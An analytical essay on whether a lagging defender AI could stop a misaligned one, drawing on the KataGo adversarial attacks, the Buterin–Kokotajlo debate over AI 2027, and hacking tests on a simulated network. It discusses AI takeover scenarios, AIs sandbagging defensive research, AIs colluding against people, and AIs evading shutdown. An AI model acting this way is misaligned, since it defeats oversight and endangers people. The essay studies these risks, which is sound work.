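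A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked in 99.9 percent of games, but only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. Once a simple rule limited when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

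KataGo plays better when it looks further ahead. The researchers measured how far it looks in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. They estimated that at 4,096 visits it was already much stronger than the best human players. The second attacker used only 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | 1,000 | 100% |
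| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching longer helped KataGo, but not nearly enough. At 10 million visits, each move would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

The second attacker played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's neural network, but it could run the network on any position to find out how KataGo would respond.

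People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to repeat.

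### Attempts to defend KataGo

After the researchers published the attack, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with the trap already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the retrained attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same trap.

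In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developers' own, which by then had been running for over a year. For another, the researchers repeatedly trained a defender to beat the latest attacker and then an attacker to beat the new defender, over nine rounds.

The third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's network made errors about large rings because it used small areas of the board to evaluate whether stones were safe. The researchers therefore built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board more directly.

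| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on examples of the trap (KataGo in May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round contest, against the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round contest, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round contest, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new attackers, although the second one made attacks considerably harder. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. A person who understood one version could easily defend against the others, but the programs seemed to learn each version separately. The researchers also found a new trick that did not involve rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The attacker using this trick won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits,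 but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

Using several different AIs to protect people may work less well if they share a weakness, as these Go programs did. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1 percent of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against a third, ELF OpenGo. But people beat those programs with the same trap, and an attacker trained against the vision transformer beat it most of the time. All these programs had learned by playing against themselves, which Tseng and colleagues think may be the source of the weakness. Defender AIs might therefore need different kinds of training, not just different designs.

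### Was the attacker the weaker mind?

By the usual measure, the attacker was the much weaker player. It had trained less, did not look as far ahead and lost to amateurs. Its success proves that a player can do better than another against almost all opponents and still lose to it nearly every time.

However, the attacker had a large advantage in knowledge. It trained solely to beat KataGo, for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor. KataGo had trained to play well in general and had never played the attacker. The attacker could also try anything against KataGo, because losing a practice game had no consequences. In Blotto terms, it could see the other side's allocation before choosing its own.

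The training process that found the trap was in some ways better at strategy than KataGo, though the program it produced played Go poorly. The people who designed that process were also far more intelligent than KataGo in general. KataGo is superhuman only at Go, and it can't wonder why it keeps losing, look up its opponent's methods or refuse to play. Pelrine's victories therefore show that a narrow superhuman ability can have a flaw that a person can find with help and then exploit alone. They don't show that a weaker general mind can beat a stronger one.

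To exploit a misaligned AI in this way, a defender AI would need something to practise on. It might have a copy to practise on if the company that built the misaligned AI had kept one. The company could then search the copy for weaknesses long before any conflict, at little risk if it kept the copy secure. Without a copy, the defender would have to learn from real encounters, and it might not survive many of them.

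### An opponent that learns

KataGo did not learn during these games, so it could fall into the same trap repeatedly, while a human player would probably become suspicious after a few losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while the attacker is searching for a weakness, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target.

The results give some reason to think a program that learned from each loss might fix its weaknesses faster than an attacker could find new ones. Blocking a known attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. A more capable AI that kept learning would probably fix a weakness like KataGo's quickly, so a weaker defender could not count on the same trick working twice.

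But the first use might be enough, because an attacker with a private copy of its opponent can practise the trick in secret and not use it until it matters.

The misaligned AI could also be the attacker. A defender AI that lags behind the strongest models might be an older model that many people have used and studied, and its opponent could have a copy to practise on. KataGo was the stronger player and still lost, so even a defender AI as capable as the strongest models could lose to a less capable AI that had found a weakness in it.

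## Whether a defender AI a few months behind could hold out

A defender AI may be less capable than its opponent because its builders started later or took more care. In July 2025, Buterin and Kokotajlo argued publicly about how far behind the defender could be and still protect anyone, and several AI researchers joined in.

They were arguing about *AI 2027*, the takeover scenario that Kokotajlo had published that April with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In its bad ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and wrongly believes it has aligned its AIs. These AIs win the government's trust and join forces with the Chinese AIs. By 2030 a system called Consensus-1 commands a huge force of robots and drones built in both countries. It releases biological weapons in major cities, almost everyone dies, and drones kill the survivors.

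### Buterin's case for the defence

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepted the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but objected to its ending, in which the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

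He estimated that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and isolation by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce spread by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles, which one person typically passes to 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a weapon to spread unnoticed. But these factors are rough guesses about natural diseases, and an attacker could design a disease with the defences in mind.

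Buterin is also more optimistic about computer security than most experts, as he admits. He argues that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would discover many flaws, but that if similar tools were openly available, developers would use them first and fix the flaws before releasing their software. Using the scenario's own numbers, he adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't secure the software that keeps people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than it is in the scenario. This is a good point about what superintelligence could do for defenders, but in the scenario all those copies belong to the attacker.

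Buterin wants people to defend themselves against persuasion with AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A superhuman persuader would then face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". He doubts that everyone could have one in time, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions. A weaker AI might detect manipulation that it could not have devised, but it might also miss the manipulation, as the people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't notice they were getting worse prices.

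### Three preconditions and a deterrent

Buterin named three preconditions for these defences to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy their security from one supplier.

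If the preconditions hold, the defenders don't need to win outright. Buterin argued that a high probability of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI already in a powerful position from attacking. Such an AI could keep what it had by doing nothing, so it would have something to lose by attacking.

Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than his story, and that Buterin's measures might prevent a sudden, total victory. He did not think they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. France might secure its power grid against hacking, for example, but would still have to defeat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies. Partial failure deters an attacker only if the survivors can seriously harm it or if it cannot try again.

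### Six months or three

Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly AI with a technology company behind it could foil any particular attack by preparing carefully. He doubted that such an AI would exist, because he expected the leading companies to merge with their rivals or crush them. If it did exist but was six months behind, he feared it would lose, perhaps because its opponent would find a strategy it had missed or a way to sabotage its countermeasures.

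He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AIs were rapidly improving other AIs, and if at least one of those companies had an aligned AI. But he expected the extra work of alignment, often called the alignment tax, to set a company back by more than three months. By his estimate, a company that did this work would fall too far behind to reassure him unless its rivals had to do it too.

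Kokotajlo did not calculate either figure, and months are an awkward way to measure a gap in thinking because the pace of research can change. If AI fitted ten years of research into each calendar year, as Aschenbrenner imagines for military technology, a defender six months behind would lack five years' worth of discoveries, compared with six months' worth at an ordinary pace.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could transform the economy, thought a six-month lag "seems fine" because building physical infrastructure takes years. He added that Buterin's argument should make people much happier about a world where only one company solves alignment, and that it was a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

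Davidson's point is strongest if the attacker needs an industrial base. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to run the power stations would soon lose its computers. The defender could build too while the attacker was building those robots. How much the lag mattered would then depend on how quickly production grew.

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the two sides have equal factories and grow at the same rate, but the defender starts six months later. The last column applies Roberson's formula for the Colonel Blotto game with twenty battlefields.

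| Time for robot production to double | Attacker's advantage in robots | Battlefields the defender wins on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 to 1 | 42% |
| 1 year | 1.4 to 1 | 35% |
| 6 months | 2 to 1 | 25% |
| 2 months | 8 to 1 | 6% |

Being six months behind is a small disadvantage for the defender if growth is slow, as Davidson says, but a nearly decisive one if growth is very fast, even before counting any difference in how well the two sides think.

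Slow construction can also work against the defender. To protect people from a biological weapon with air filters, the defender would have to install them in millions of buildings before the attack, while the attacker might need only one laboratory to make the weapon. If the attacker already had enough robots to manage without people, it could strike while the defender was still fitting filters.

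### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Buterin's defences would come from AIs, and that in the scenario all the best AIs are on the same side. If a defence threatened their plans, those AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Even having hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, because they would train their AIs on similar data with similar methods. This worry seems realistic, because the Go programs shared a weakness despite their different designs.

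Davidson thought people might catch the AIs holding back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to hold back again.

Kokotajlo was less hopeful, and compared the company's staff to the public watching OpenAI. Many people worry about OpenAI gaining unaccountable power and could list reforms for it to adopt. OpenAI has not adopted most of them, but people don't agree that this proves bad intent. In the same way, an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. He conceded that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI.

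This part of the dispute is not really about months, because the misaligned AI's only opponents might be unaided people.

### Does defensive AI arrive in time?

Yudkowsky asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions some users develop during long conversations with chatbots. He noted that even after Covid-19, governments had not invested heavily in fast defences against the next pandemic.

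Computer security in 2026 offers a better test, because both attackers and defenders want the latest models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported evidence on both sides. In September Dave Chismon, a senior official there, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But software makers were then issuing fixes at a record rate, and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

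The rise came soon afterwards. In November the agency said it had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used no new weaknesses. The victims had neglected basic precautions, and AI made it faster and cheaper to exploit that neglect.

Defensive AI does exist, and some organisations use it well, which partly answers Yudkowsky's question. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks using several of them to look for flaws in a test version of its research platform, and fixed several real problems. But finding a flaw protects only the organisations that repair it, so even a defender AI as good as its opponent would depend on many slow organisations to act on its advice.

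### Deals between AIs

Buterin hopes for a world with many powerful AIs, so that no single one can dominate. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, replied that if all the AIs were misaligned, they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A balance of power among AIs protects people only if some of the AIs want to protect them or have some other reason to.

One participant suggested that a misaligned AI could do better by helping people defeat two rivals, in exchange for 80 percent of all future resources, than by splitting them three ways with those rivals. Davidson thought people had some advantages in making such deals, because they can offer terms openly and back them with laws. AIs plotting to seize power would be lying and breaking the law, so they would have less reason to trust one another's promises. A single defector could also expose all the other plotters.

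Thane Ruthenis, another participant, answered that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence. It would betray them once they were no longer useful, and it could rig any tool it gave them for checking its honesty. The Tlaxcalans' alliance with Cortés ended in a similar betrayal.

Finnveden favours offering deals anyway. But he thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that people would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would save them. Davidson replied that an AI with modest wants might accept much less, and that a few people could make the offer without everyone's consent. Both points are reasonable, but they make survival depend on what the AI wants.

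### Who holds the better cards?

In Buterin's scenario, the rest of the world still has substantial defenses. Kokotajlo expected a trusted superintelligence to be both more skilled and in a stronger position.

Finnveden considered whether the American government could prevent this by having different companies supply the AIs for different military units. Kokotajlo thought it could but wouldn't, because splitting up the military would slow the race with China, officials would already believe OpenBrain's AIs were safe, and the AIs would be very good at lobbying to keep things that way.

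A misaligned side might not need to think better than people to defeat them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes. He supposes that around 2036 somebody trains an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers used for the training could then run several hundred million copies for a year.

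That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and about 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky thinks they could eventually build up enough military equipment to defeat everyone else.

People could try to switch off the computers, but he expects the AIs to find somewhere safe, for instance by persuading or paying people to rent property for them. He also expects companies to put AIs throughout the economy, and perhaps in charge of weapons, because this is profitable. If so, Hoel's comparison of a new AI to a StarCraft player with a single worker would be badly wrong.

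Karnofsky's AIs think about as well as people do, so the record of asymmetric wars applies to them more directly than to a superintelligence. That record is still not very comforting, since many of the weak sides survived only because their opponents could safely give up and go home.

Karnofsky's argument also assumes that the AIs cooperate with one another against people. In reply to the idea that competing companies would balance each other, he writes that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". But aligned copies would count on the human side. A company that had aligned its AI could run hundreds of millions of defenders on its own training computers, and their numbers might make up for being a few months behind. His argument is therefore a reason to care about what share of the world's AIs are aligned, as well as how capable the best of them is, and strategy-stealing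 also works best when that share is large.

### Two months in a simulated network

A recent test provides some direct evidence of what a few months can change. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported a test in which OpenAI's models tried, without human help, to break into the simulated network of an imaginary research company. The network's designers had spent five months on it, had not deliberately left a way in, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Experts had also reviewed its security.

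| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, so complete failure and complete success were about two months apart. That fits Kokotajlo's fear that a six-month lag is too long.

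The models' underlying abilities may differ much less than the results suggest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports how GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on separate, shorter tasks. Sol scored 94 percent and Astra 100 percent on simulated network attacks. They scored 85 and 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws, and 51 and 52 percent on avoiding detection.

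Small differences in reliability add up when every step of a long task must succeed. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 30-step task in about 74 percent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish in about 4 percent. This exaggerates the effect because real models can retry a failed step, but it shows how a modest lead could decide a long operation. The card games fit this pattern, since the gap between strong and weak models was widest in the most complex games.

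Sol's failure does not show a qualitative gap either. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute said that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. Sol also belongs to OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so some of the difference may come from size rather than two months of progress.

The attackers also had an easier job than they would against a real company. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The network was small. Most importantly, it had automatic security controls but nobody watching for intruders, so the test did not measure whether a defender AI could have noticed and stopped the attack. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

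The results do suggest how a lag could affect preparation. If the imaginary company had looked for weaknesses with GPT-5.6 Sol, two models behind an attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra, it would probably have found no complete way in and might have concluded that it was safe. With GPT-6 Astra, one model behind, it would have found at least one, though GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper.

A real defender would also have more time, because the company could search its own network for months before anyone attacked and fix each weakness it found. GPT-6.2 Astra would then have faced a network that was harder to attack than the one in the test, but only if the company's staff had made the repairs.
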